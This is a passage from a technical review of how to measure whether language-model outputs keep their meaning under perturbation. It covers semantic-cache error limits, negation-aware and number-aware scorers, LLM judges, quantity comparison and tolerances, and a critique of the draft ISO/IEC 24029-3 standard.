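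Error limits are harder to guarantee for semantic caches because their questions arrive over time. vCache, a method from 2025, fits a separate S-shaped curve for each stored answer, relating similarity to the chance that the answer is correct. It then uses the curve to make a cautious estimate of that chance. When the estimate is too uncertain, vCache gets a new answer from the language model and uses it to label the stored one as correct or incorrect. Its error limit holds if the curve has the right shape and the questions are independent draws from the same distribution.

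Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, compared several methods on five streams of questions, with three error limits for each stream. Fixed cut-offs of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 stayed within the limit in only 9 or 10 of the 15 tests. A conformal cut-off did so in 12, and vCache in 14, with a worst error rate of 1.43 times the limit. But when the questions were sorted by category and the limit was 1%, a conformal cut-off set on the first tenth of the stream had an error rate more than eleven times the limit, because the start of the stream didn't resemble the rest and the exchangeability assumption failed.

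vCache's limit also depends on what its labels measure. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a similar cache and found that between 62% and 92% of the answers it reused were wrong, because the labels recorded only whether a stored answer agreed with the model's new one. That is less of a problem for a robustness test, which is about agreement anyway. But someone still has to decide whether two answers agree, and a tester who leaves that decision to the scorer can't use the labels to check the scorer.

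Cui and colleagues' own method stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. It takes a random share of the questions it could have answered from the cache, sends them to the language model instead, and uses the errors it finds to estimate the total. A robustness tester could do the same by having people read a random 5% of the pairs that the scorer accepted. If they found three false passes, the best estimate for the unread 95% would be 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57. The estimate requires random selection and correct labels, but no assumptions about the scorer or the order of the pairs. With only three errors found, though, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 167.

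## Negation: a metric retrained to notice "not"

Frias found that a similarity check can accept an instruction and its reversal as equivalent, and that changing the cut-off hardly helps. Another possible fix is to retrain the scorer on reversed sentences. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) tried this for negation in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. Their scorers became much more sensitive to the word "not", but got worse at some other tasks.

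### Why "not" has little weight

A model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so texts that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" share most of their words and would fit into many of the same conversations. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high similarity of such pairs, and of antonyms, to this training method.

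Predicting words also gives a model little reason to learn what "not" means. "Bird" is an easy guess after "A robin is a", but thousands of words could truthfully follow "A robin is not a". *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), an early test, found that BERT rated the true ending more probable than a false one for every affirmative sentence of this kind and for none of the negative ones. BERT did much better on negative sentences that people might actually write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy".

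In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) found that BERT's top prediction was "fly" after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". But when they trained it on artificial sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly, so BERT can learn negation from labelled examples.

Newer encoders can have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96 with the SONAR encoder. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

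### Building the training data

Anschütz and colleagues wrote a program that finds a sentence's main verb and applies simple rules:

- If the sentence is already negative, remove the negation: "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do."
- If the main verb is an ordinary verb, add "do" and "not": "I enjoyed it so much" becomes "I did not enjoy it so much."
- If the sentence has a verb such as "be" or "will", add "not" to that: "I'm very hungry" becomes "I'm not very hungry."

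Their dataset, CANNOT, pairs each of about 17,000 sentences with a negated or contradictory version and with an equivalent version written by a paraphrasing model. The team then added every pair in reverse order, bringing the total to 68,780 pairs, half of them equivalent and half not.

The program wrote only 2,110 of the contradictory sentences. Another 14,970 came from a collection of true and false claims based on Wikipedia, where the false claim often contains an antonym instead of "not". The team kept a Wikipedia pair only if its word overlap was at least 0.55, but described no such rule for the paraphrases. This could bring back the confounder that Frias described, because a model might learn to treat heavy overlap as a sign of contradiction.

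The team used the data to retrain two scorers. NegMPNet is a whole-text encoder, trained to move the embeddings of paraphrases closer together and those of contradictory sentences further apart. NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT, which takes a text and a reference and directly predicts a quality score. The team trained NegBLEURT to predict 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a contradiction, and added 9,264 translations with human ratings so that it would still detect other kinds of error.

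### What the DEMETR figure measures

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of about 31,000 examples for testing translation metrics. Each example has a human translation as the reference, a machine translation, and a copy of the machine translation with one deliberate error. One negation example changes "recommended" to "didn't recommend" in a sentence about a committee recommending a resignation.

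Metrics use different scales, so the benchmark compares the drop in score from the error with the drop from an empty text:

*z* = (score of translation − score of altered copy) / (score of translation − score of empty text).

Suppose a metric gives the translation 0.80, the negated copy 0.74 and an empty text 0.40. Then *z* = (0.80 − 0.74)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.15. A value of 0 means the error doesn't change the score, and 1 means it lowers the score as much as deleting the whole text. Karpinska and colleagues call the ratio a rough estimate because it depends heavily on the empty text's score.

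The ratio of 0.15 isn't the share of negations that the metric detects. BERTScore ranked the correct translation above the altered copy for 98% of critical errors, a group that includes negation. But its average *z* was only 0.21 for negation, compared with 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. A cut-off strict enough to reject a typical negated sentence would therefore also reject many harmless changes of case.

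### Gains and costs

The table shows *z* for five kinds of change. MPNet is the encoder from which the team made NegMPNet.

| Change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

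Both retrained scorers react far more strongly to negation. Anschütz and colleagues argue that their stronger reaction to antonyms suggests they learned to do more than look for "not", but the training data also contained antonyms.

Only the two MPNet columns compare a model before and after retraining. NegBLEURT started from a much smaller version of BLEURT than BLEURT-20, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.93 doesn't measure the effect of the new data alone. In another benchmark, the smaller model was insensitive to swapped words both before and after retraining, which may explain why NegBLEURT hardly reacts to shuffled words.

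Both scorers have weaknesses that would cause problems in a robustness test. A misspelled word lowers NegBLEURT's score almost three quarters as much as an antonym, so a typo in an otherwise correct answer could cause a false alarm. NegMPNet became less sensitive to replaced names, and replacing numbers doesn't change either scorer's output much.

NegMPNet also got worse at retrieval (finding documents relevant to a query). Its average retrieval score on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, fell from 43.10 to 36.12. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that retraining didn't harm the general quality of the embeddings, because gains on other tasks kept the overall average close to its old value (57.16, down from 58.78). That conclusion understates the loss for anyone who needs retrieval, but a robustness tester could use a separate encoder for that.

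A more relevant loss is in recognizing pairs of texts with the same meaning. The average score fell from 83.04 to 79.05, and the score on one set of duplicate questions fell from 90.15 to 77.69. A robustness scorer has to do a similar task, so a tester who adopts NegMPNet should check its false-alarm rate as well as its response to "not".

### What a rule about verbs leaves out

Adding "not" to the main verb is only one way to reverse or weaken a statement. The pairs below show five others, along with the decision an ideal scorer would make for each.

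| Type | Original answer | New answer | Ideal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not all the tablets are safe. | All the tablets are not safe. | Ambiguous, so ask a person |
| Double negation | The door is locked. | The door is not unlocked. | Same |
| Antonym | The valve is open. | The valve is closed. | Different |
| "Unless" | Take it if you have a fever. | Take it unless you have a fever. | Different |
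| Weakened obligation | Staff must wear gloves. | Staff should wear gloves. | Different |

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. "All the tablets are not safe" can mean that none are safe or that only some are, and only the second reading matches the original. The program's rules would turn "All the tablets are safe" into this ambiguous sentence. The label "different" would be correct under either reading, but the pair wouldn't teach a model to tell the readings apart. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives another example, "Not the first time that they pulled that off", where "not" applies only to "the first time", since they did pull it off.

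Double negation tests for the opposite mistake. A scorer that treats an extra "not" as a reversal would wrongly flag "locked" and "not unlocked" as different in meaning. DEMETR can't reveal such false alarms, because its altered translations all contain errors.

"Unless" and "should" can change an instruction without any "not". A change from "must" to "should" is especially difficult for an entailment scorer to detect. If staff must wear gloves, then arguably they also should, so the lenient entailment rule would accept the pair even though gloves are no longer compulsory. The embedding-based drift guard that Frias audited did even worse on weakened obligations than on negation.

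Truong and colleagues used a wider range of training sentences. They had GPT-3.5 negate each of about 31,000 sentences in four ways. For a sentence about a plane in flight, the negations included "is not flying", "there is no […] plane", "non-flying" and "grounded". They trained the same MPNet encoder on these sentences and called the resulting model HedgeMPNet.

The NevIR benchmark pairs contrasting queries, each with one relevant document. A model must rank the two documents correctly for both queries, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. MPNet succeeded on 8.1% of pairs, NegMPNet on 18.1% and HedgeMPNet on 40.6%. NegMPNet's large gain on DEMETR therefore didn't make it reliable with other forms of negation. More varied training data helped HedgeMPNet, but its retrieval score on MTEB fell to 35.75.

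HedgeMPNet gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.39, down from 0.81 with MPNet. It didn't simply learn to penalize negative words, because the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

However, this training probably wouldn't help detect weakened obligations. It also treats hedged sentences, which express doubt or caution, as close to the original. For example, "I will probably go to school" counts as a match for "I will go to school", and the list of hedging words includes "should" and "may". Frias mentions this work as a possible basis for better checks, but treating hedged sentences as close to firm ones could make a change from "must" to "should" harder to detect.

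### Whether NLI models escape the problem

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that the standard NLI datasets seldom require models to handle negation well, even though the models have a label for contradiction. They examined 100 items with negation from each of three datasets. In about half or more of them, removing the negation would not change the correct label.

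They then wrote 4,500 new items by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had people label them. The last two columns show the accuracy of RoBERTa, the best of the three models they tested on the original items.

| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Negations that don't affect the label | Accuracy, original items | Accuracy, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% | 75.8% | 62.5% |
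| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% | 91.6% | 51.9% |
| MNLI | 22.6% | 52% | 87.9% | 66.7% |

Always choosing the most common label would have scored 78.9% on the new RTE items and 56.5% on the new SNLI items, better than RoBERTa did on either. Training on 70% of the new items raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the rest to 88.2% for RTE and 75.3% for SNLI. For MNLI, which has longer and more varied texts, accuracy rose only from 64.0% to 67.3%. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports substantial gains after adding 306,000 training pairs, so a larger supply of suitable examples seems to help.

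Despite these results, an NLI model may still catch a plain reversal. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that words such as "not" and "never" are a strong sign of contradiction in NLI datasets. A model can therefore label "The water is safe" and "The water is not safe" correctly by reacting to the extra word. The same shortcut would produce false alarms on equivalent pairs. In another experiment they cite, adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses cut accuracy almost to zero on items whose correct label was entailment or neutral.

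All three models in the 2020 experiments are old. A tester who plans to use a newer one could run it on the same 4,500 items, which are public.

### Language models as judges

Large language models react much more strongly to negation than the early encoders did, but how much it lowers their scores varies from model to model. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven of them rate the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100. The texts were identical except for one sentence, where the team had inserted "not", replaced a name or date, or swapped "and" with "or". All seven models gave their lowest average scores to negation.

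When the whole text was a single sentence, the average score for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions gave credit for a shared topic, so a score of 52 isn't necessarily a mistake. But a cut-off of 50 would accept many negations from one judge and few from another.

The differences were larger in long texts. When one sentence in a text of 15 to 19 sentences was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A cut-off of 90 would wrongly pass these pairs. Long answers thus cause the same difficulty for a judge that gives an overall score as for BERTScore.

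The wording of the instructions also changed the scores. Gemma gave texts with a negated sentence an average score of 81 under the main instructions, which described four score bands. Removing the bands raised the average to 91. With a different scale, which reserves its top level for complete equivalence, the average was 64. A test report should therefore include the judge's full instructions as well as its name and cut-off.

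Aksoy and colleagues point out that their negation test always inserts "not", so it can't show whether a judge's score depends on the meaning of the sentence or only on the presence of that word. A tester can check by adding two kinds of pair to the calibration set: reversals without "not", such as "open" and "closed", and equivalent answers where only one contains "not", such as "locked" and "not unlocked".

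## Numbers: a test of thirteen embedding models

NegMPNet and NegBLEURT, the two scorers that Anschütz and colleagues retrained, react strongly to "not" but hardly at all to a changed number. In one DEMETR example, the year in which a consulate opened changes from 1979 to 1997. Such number errors lowered NegMPNet's score by 2% as much as deleting the whole text did, compared with 65% for negation. The figure for number errors was 1% for MPNet before retraining, 5% for BLEURT-20 and 9% for NegBLEURT. Karpinska and colleagues found a figure of 4.4% for BERTScore. Putting a sentence in lower case affected that score more than seven times as much as changing a number.

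Scorers can also make the opposite mistake, because the same quantity can look very different on the page.

| Original answer | New answer | Wording | Ideal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 mg. | Take 50 mg. | Almost identical | Different |
| Take 0.5 g. | Take 500 mg. | Different number and unit | Same |
| Profit rose by 2%. | Profit rose by 20%. | Almost identical | Different |
| The fee is $1.5 million. | The fee is $1,500,000. | Different format | Same |
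| Take 8 mg. | Take 5 to 10 mg. | A range replaces a value | Different |
| The fund has 1,025 investors. | The fund has about 1,000 investors. | Rounded | Depends on the precision needed |
| Pay by 3 April 2026. | Pay by 03/04/2026. | Different format | Same in Britain, different in the US |

### A thousand questions about finance

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on their EmbedNum-1K dataset. They started with questions from the financial industry and kept 545 that compare one number with a threshold, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" (The P/E ratio is a company's share price divided by its earnings per share.) A language model wrote a second version of each question with "above" and "below" swapped, and the team selected 1,000 questions with equal numbers of each kind.

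The language model then wrote two answers per question that differ only in the number, such as "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180". An embedding model gets a question right if the correct answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Accuracy averaged 0.54 across all models and 18 versions of the dataset, each with numbers in a different format. Embedding models built on large language models averaged 0.56, and older encoders averaged 0.51. The table shows the average over all 13 models for some of the formats.

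| Number format | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One digit after "0." | 0.8 | 62% |
| Percentage | 8% | 60% |
| One-digit integer | 8 | 56% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51% |
| Four-digit integer | 3035 | 50% |

The newer models' advantage also depends on how the numbers are written. On numbers such as 0.8, the six non-commercial models built on language models averaged 68%, while the five older encoders averaged 52%. On four-digit integers, both groups averaged 50%. Extra training on financial text didn't clearly help.

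### Why the number gets lost

The way models split text into tokens is a likely cause of the low accuracy, but probably not the main one. "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100", and you can't tell from any one of these pieces that the number is over a thousand. Models were less accurate on numbers with more significant figures, which fits this explanation. But when Deng and colleagues wrote the numbers as words, which are less likely to break into meaningless pieces, most models improved only slightly.

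The other likely cause is that embedding models are trained to put texts on the same subject close together, and two sentences about a company's P/E ratio have the same subject whatever the ratio is. When the team removed the financial context and asked "Which number is above 200?", accuracy generally rose.

They also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 1,000 sentences about a shareholder, identical except for the size of the holding, which ran from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarity scores close to 1, while the numbers on their own were less similar. The shared wording seems to obscure the differences between the numbers.

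### From questions to pairs of answers

EmbedNum-1K compares a question with possible answers, whereas a robustness test compares two outputs. To match a question with the right answer, an embedding must capture "above" and "below" as well as the numbers. The values 180 and 220 are equally far from 200, so an embedding that recorded every number perfectly but ignored "above" would do no better than chance. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the two answers have similar embeddings.

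The models also did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. A model that tended to rank larger numbers higher, regardless of the question, would show the same pattern. Because the task only ranks two answers, it can't measure a false-pass rate at any cut-off.

Opitz and Michail (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, where they compared short measurements using 24 embedding models. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because the first two share ".5". When choosing which of two measurements was closer to a third, the models averaged 68% accuracy and the best reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models were not clearly better.

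Neither of the two models consistently gave high similarities to the same quantity in different units, such as 1 meter and 100 centimeters. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B rated "nine liters" as unlike every amount in digits, including "9 liters". Opitz and Michail tried giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that might hold numerical information, but this helped only a little on new pairs. Frias's audit found the same weakness in a deployed check, which was particularly bad at detecting changed quantities.

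### Entailment models and quantities

An entailment scorer should handle these cases better, because "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" contradict each other. Early NLI models often missed such contradictions. In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) took pairs of news sentences where one entailed the other and changed a number in the second, for example from 79 deaths to 80. An early GPT model was right on 72% of the original pairs but 51% of the 218 changed ones.

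Some of these errors are harmless in a robustness test. In 43% of them the model chose "neutral" instead of "contradiction", and the strict two-way rule treats both labels as a difference. In the remaining errors, about 28% of the changed pairs, the model presumably chose "entailment", which could lead to false passes.

Some later models made mistakes in both directions. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used the language model SOLAR to check statements about clinical trials. It did badly when the same quantity appeared in different units. It also accepted a statement that a trial with a 21-day treatment cycle had a 30-day cycle. When the team tried other values from 26 to 34 days, SOLAR accepted only 28, 30 and 31, which are all lengths of a month. The error appeared only when the prompt included two worked examples, so a small change to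 the prompt can affect how a judge treats numbers.

Language models also have no fixed standard for how close two numbers must be to count as equivalent. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) changed the numbers in claims, then had several models judge whether evidence supported them. One model treated the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 as minor, but treated it as significant once the prompt included examples of altered numbers.

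Those examples also made the models reject more correct claims. With the examples, Qwen3-32B rejected 89% of wrong approximations, up from 78%, but accepted only 59% of correct ones, down from 74%. In a robustness test, this would mean a higher detection rate and more false alarms.

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Pro correctly rejected 74% of claims with altered numbers. That average understates how well the model would do in most robustness tests, because it includes claims with the number hidden behind "#" symbols (17% accuracy) and claims with a minus sign added (39%). Accuracy on the other kinds of wrong number or range was between 86% and 93%.

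Training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on altered claims raised its accuracy to 98%. But on another dataset, which altered the number in the evidence instead, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 91% without the training. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to about 98% on both datasets. As with negation, the model learned the kinds of error in its training data and did not reliably generalize to others.

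### Comparing the quantities directly

The usual remedy is to take the numbers out of the text and compare them separately.

1. Find every quantity in both answers, including numbers written as words.
2. Record its unit, what it refers to, and any qualifier such as "about" or "more than".
3. Convert units and dates to a standard form, and store a range as a lower and an upper limit.
4. Match each quantity with the one in the other answer that refers to the same thing.
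5. Compare the values within a tolerance chosen before the test.
6. If any values disagree, fail the pair, whatever its similarity score. Otherwise, let the ordinary scorer decide.

Suppose the original answer is "Give 0.5 g every 6 hours, up to 2 g a day", and the answer to the perturbed prompt is "Give 500 mg every 6 hours, up to 4 g a day."

| What it refers to | Original | New | After conversion | Result |
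|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | 0.5 g | 500 mg | 500 mg and 500 mg | Match |
| Time between doses | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours and 6 hours | Match |
| Daily maximum | 2 g | 4 g | 2,000 mg and 4,000 mg | Mismatch |

The pair fails because the daily maximum has doubled, even if its similarity of 0.97 is above the cut-off of 0.90. Changing 0.5 g to 500 mg, which is the same amount, does not make a pair fail.

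A program that compares the quantities in two texts must also record what each one refers to. Otherwise it would treat "Give adults 10 mg and children 5 mg" as equivalent to "Give adults 5 mg and children 10 mg", because both contain the same two quantities.

Ravichander and colleagues built an early system of this kind, called Q-REAS, which could also add and subtract quantities. It labelled 98% of their 218 changed pairs correctly, almost twice as many as the GPT model. But on three collections of real sentences, it was on average only half a point better than always choosing the most common label. Comparing numbers is easy, but many pairs also require understanding the words around them.

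### Choosing a tolerance

If *a* is the original value, *b* the new one and *τ* the tolerance, two values match when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *τ* × |*a*|.

Q-REAS allows 2% either way for a quantity described as "about" some number, so "about 1,000" covers 980 to 1,020. *NumPert* counts "about 1000 dollars" as a correct approximation of 1,025 dollars, which Q-REAS would reject. Either choice is defensible, but testers have to report which one they used. Setting the tolerance by type of quantity also makes sense, with perhaps zero for a dose and 5% for a population estimate.

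A percentage tolerance doesn't work for limits, because 24.9 is within 0.4% of 25 but $24.9 million is not "more than $25 million". The program has to store "more than 25" as the range above 25, excluding 25 itself, and check whether 24.9 falls inside it. Q-REAS stores "fewer than 10" as a range that includes 10, so it would presumably accept exactly 10.

A tolerance, like a similarity cut-off, isn't transitive. At 2%, 100 matches 102 and 102 matches 104, but 100 doesn't match 104.

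### Where extraction fails

Suppose the answer to the perturbed prompt is instead "Give half a gram four times a day, and no more than that." This means the same as the original answer, since four doses of 0.5 g make 2 g a day. But the program finds no daily maximum, because "that" refers to a total the answer never states. It also has to match "every 6 hours" with "four times a day".

The tester must decide how the program treats a quantity with no counterpart. Counting it as a mismatch makes this pair a false alarm, but ignoring it means an answer that omits the daily maximum can pass.

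Ravichander and colleagues found similar problems when they examined Q-REAS's errors. In "A mortar attack killed four people and injured 80", the system had to infer that "80" refers to people. It could also wrongly compare the two people injured in an attack with the two people who carried it out. Abbreviations were also a problem. For example, "m" can stand for meters, but in a financial text it more likely means millions.

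Simple search patterns leave out even more. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes numbers in maths problems using a number finder that deliberately skips years, ordinals such as "3rd" and fractions such as "1/2". That is sensible when the aim is to avoid breaking a problem, but in a robustness test the same finder would miss a change from "1/2 tablet" to "1/4 tablet". It would also skip "2000 mg", because it treats any number from 1900 to 2099 as a year.

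A language model could extract quantities more flexibly, but it might misread or invent some. Whichever method the tester uses, people should mark the quantities in a sample of real outputs and count how many the program misses or assigns to the wrong thing. Pairs with unmatched quantities can go to a person instead of passing or failing automatically.

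## The draft ISO standard on statistical robustness assessment

A tester has to choose the perturbations, scorer, cut-off, tolerance for numbers and failure-rate limit, and two careful testers could differ on each of these. A technical standard could settle some of the choices. The closest candidate is ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft prepared by the International Organization for Standardization and its sister body IEC. It is the third part of a series on the robustness of neural networks and covers statistical methods, which test a network on many sample inputs. Part 2 covers formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically.

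"DIS" stands for Draft International Standard, the version that national standards bodies vote on. ISO closed the vote on 28 April 2026, the latest stage on record as of December 2026. The cover carries a warning that the text may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. A supplier who follows it today can therefore claim only to have used a draft from a particular date.

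The clause numbers in the December 2025 text don't match its own cross-references, so citations should include clause titles. For example, the text refers to subclause 7.3.3 for a rule on thresholds, but that subclause describes a method that has no threshold.

### Stability and sensitivity

The draft defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Sensitivity is the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the input varies. If *f*(*x*) is the output for the original input and *f*(*x′*) the output for the perturbed one, the two conditions are:

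- Stability: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)
- Sensitivity: the distance between *f*(*x′*) and *f*(*x*) is no more than some limit *ε*.

"Sensitivity" is a confusing name for this, because "sensitive" normally describes a system that reacts strongly. The draft uses the word in that normal sense elsewhere, for a model whose performance drops after small changes. The definition also includes variation in the model's confidence, which is separate from its output.

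Both conditions are easy to check for a classifier. The draft's examples suit classifiers and come from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language systems. A tester swaps neighbouring characters or adds a random web address to a text, then checks whether the output changes. For sentiment analysis, the tester adds a positive phrase and checks that the model's confidence in the positive label doesn't fall by more than a set amount. The draft also discusses speech recognition, which outputs text, but a recording normally has one correct transcript.

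For free text, an exact match is too strict a test of "invariant output", because even an unchanged prompt often produces different text when it is run again. If "invariant" means "the same in meaning", the tester needs a scorer *s* and a cut-off *t*, and the output counts as stable when *s* ≥ *t*.

Sensitivity, like stability, needs a scorer, because a neighbourhood requires a distance. The draft doesn't supply a scorer for either property. The obvious distance is 1 − *s*, which makes the condition *s* ≥ 1 − *ε*. Stability with a cut-off of 0.8 is then the same test as sensitivity with a neighbourhood of 0.2. The two properties remain distinct only if the tester uses a different kind of scorer for each, such as two-way entailment for stability and a graded similarity for sensitivity.

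The draft also describes reachability, which concerns whether an agent can end up in certain states over a series of steps. It recommends statistical tests of reachability only for networks with a small output space, which rules out free text, even though a long conversation with a chatbot would seem to fit the description.

### What a tester has to do

ISO documents use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The table applies the main requirements and recommendations to an invented chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicine leaflets.

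| Clause title | What the draft asks for | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Shall document the robustness objectives and metrics. Should describe and justify the perturbations. | Answers keep their meaning when a question has one or two typos, as many real messages do. |
| Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods | Shall document the intended domain and the unusual conditions under test. | Questions in English about 200 leaflets, including misspelled drug names |
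| Thresholding process | Shall set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and on good practice. | A failure rate below 5% for questions about doses |
| Verification and validation | Shall test each part of the domain against its own threshold, and test perturbations separately (where possible) and in meaningful combinations. | Separate results for doses and storage, each with typos, paraphrases and both together |
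| Acquisition of data for robustness assessment | Shall document and justify how the data were obtained, including any automated tools. | The name of the model that wrote the paraphrases |
| Operation and monitoring | Shall repeat the test regularly on representative data, with the same thresholds. | A monthly sample of patients' messages |

These are sensible requirements, and some commercial tests would not meet them. IBM's metric, for example, appears to pool typos and paraphrases into one score, which could hide a serious weakness to paraphrases.

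However, judging each result separately makes a good system more likely to fail at least one test. The chatbot is tested on two kinds of question with three kinds of perturbation, which gives six failure rates. If it has a 95% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 74% chance of passing all six (0.95⁶). The draft doesn't explain how to allow for this.

The draft also doesn't require a minimum number of pairs or a confidence interval for the failure rate, which is surprising in a document about statistical methods. The system "shall be considered robust" along the property under test if the measured rate is lower than the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a generator that fails on 9 of 100 pairs passes, although the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 5% to 16%.

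Developers can also choose whether to set the limit at the start of the project or during development. If they set it during development, they must take a baseline evaluation into account. A developer who measures a baseline failure rate of 14% could then set the limit at 15%. The draft allows developers to set the limit after this measurement, but it requires them to justify their choice, so an auditor could object.

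The requirement to reuse the same thresholds after deployment assumes that the scorer stays the same. If the supplier updates the scorer, the tester would have to keep the old version or recalibrate the new one.

### Minimal pairs

The draft describes three kinds of test data. A common dataset is an ordinary collection of inputs, which the tester can perturb automatically. Set-level contrastive data consists of a collection of normal inputs and a separate collection of abnormal inputs. Instance-level contrastive data matches each normal input with an abnormal counterpart. For this kind, the draft recommends minimal pairs, which differ only in the feature under test.

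"How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofin can I take?" form a minimal pair for spelling. "What's the most ibuprofen I'm allowed?" changes the vocabulary and tone, and arguably the question, because "the most" means a maximum while "how much" could mean a single dose. The first and third questions form a minimal pair only if the test is of wording in general, and then a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

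This recommendation covers the prompts, but testing a scorer requires separate minimal pairs. Frias's sets of close and distant rewordings, for example, showed whether an encoder responded to meaning or to shared words. The draft has no rules about data for testing a scorer.

ISO notes that metamorphic tests need no annotated data because they compare outputs. That is true of a classifier. With free text, the tester doesn't have to write correct answers to the prompts, but people still have to label pairs of outputs so that the tester can choose a cut-off and measure the scorer's mistakes.

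### A rule for one threshold out of two

A semantic equivalence test would follow the clause on "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation". That clause's thresholding process governs the failure-rate limit but contains no rule for setting the scorer's cut-off for equivalence.

Suppose a generator changes the meaning of 20% of its answers. Two testers use the same scorer with different cut-offs, and both set a failure-rate limit of 10% in advance. The error rates below are invented. The measured failure rate is *F* = *d* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true share of changed answers, *d* is the share of changed answers that the scorer flags, and *a* is the share of unchanged answers that it flags by mistake.

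| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, *d* | 40% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, *a* | 2% | 15% |
| Measured failure rate, *F* | 9.6% | 27% |
| Result under the draft | Robust | Not robust |

Both testers followed the thresholding process. The first must call the generator robust even though it changes the meaning of one answer in five.

A tester could also choose the cut-off after seeing the scores. Fixing the failure-rate limit in advance doesn't prevent this.

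Two other requirements partly fill the gap. The developer must document the metrics for each robustness objective, which should include the scorer. The draft also requires a detailed specification of the system's expected behaviour under perturbation, "if applicable and needed" for the chosen method. Free text clearly needs one, and the cut-off seems to belong in it. A careful tester would record the scorer's version, the cut-off, the labelled pairs used to set it and the resulting error rates, but a supplier who wrote only "BERTScore, 0.85" could plausibly argue that this was enough.

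The draft is stricter about tools that prepare the data than about tools that score the answers. Raj and colleagues used one paraphrase detector both to select reworded questions and to compare the answers. The draft would require them to document and justify its use as a filter on the questions, but its use as a scorer would fall only under the general requirement to document metrics. The stricter rule seems more necessary for the scorer, because an error there directly changes the verdict.

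### Methods that only compare models

The draft limits the use of two other methods. One, based on how separable the data are, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter a network's decision by estimating how fast the output can change near that input. If the winning label leads by 0.6, and the lead can shrink by at most 3 for each unit of change in the input, then the input must change by at least 0.6/3 = 0.2 before the decision can change. The other method measures the curvature of the surface that a network's outputs form, on the theory that a simpler surface means a more robust network.

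For both methods, ISO recommends comparing different models and advises against using the result "in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". It gives little explanation, but the reason may be that neither method has an obvious pass mark.

An average similarity score has the same weakness and should be restricted in the same way. In Raj and colleagues' study, one model's consistency score varied enormously with the metric used, although the ranking of models often stayed the same.

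A failure rate is different, because it is meant to estimate something with a meaning of its own, the share of answers that changed. It does so only if the tester knows the scorer's error rates. Rearranging the formula above gives

*p* = (*F* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

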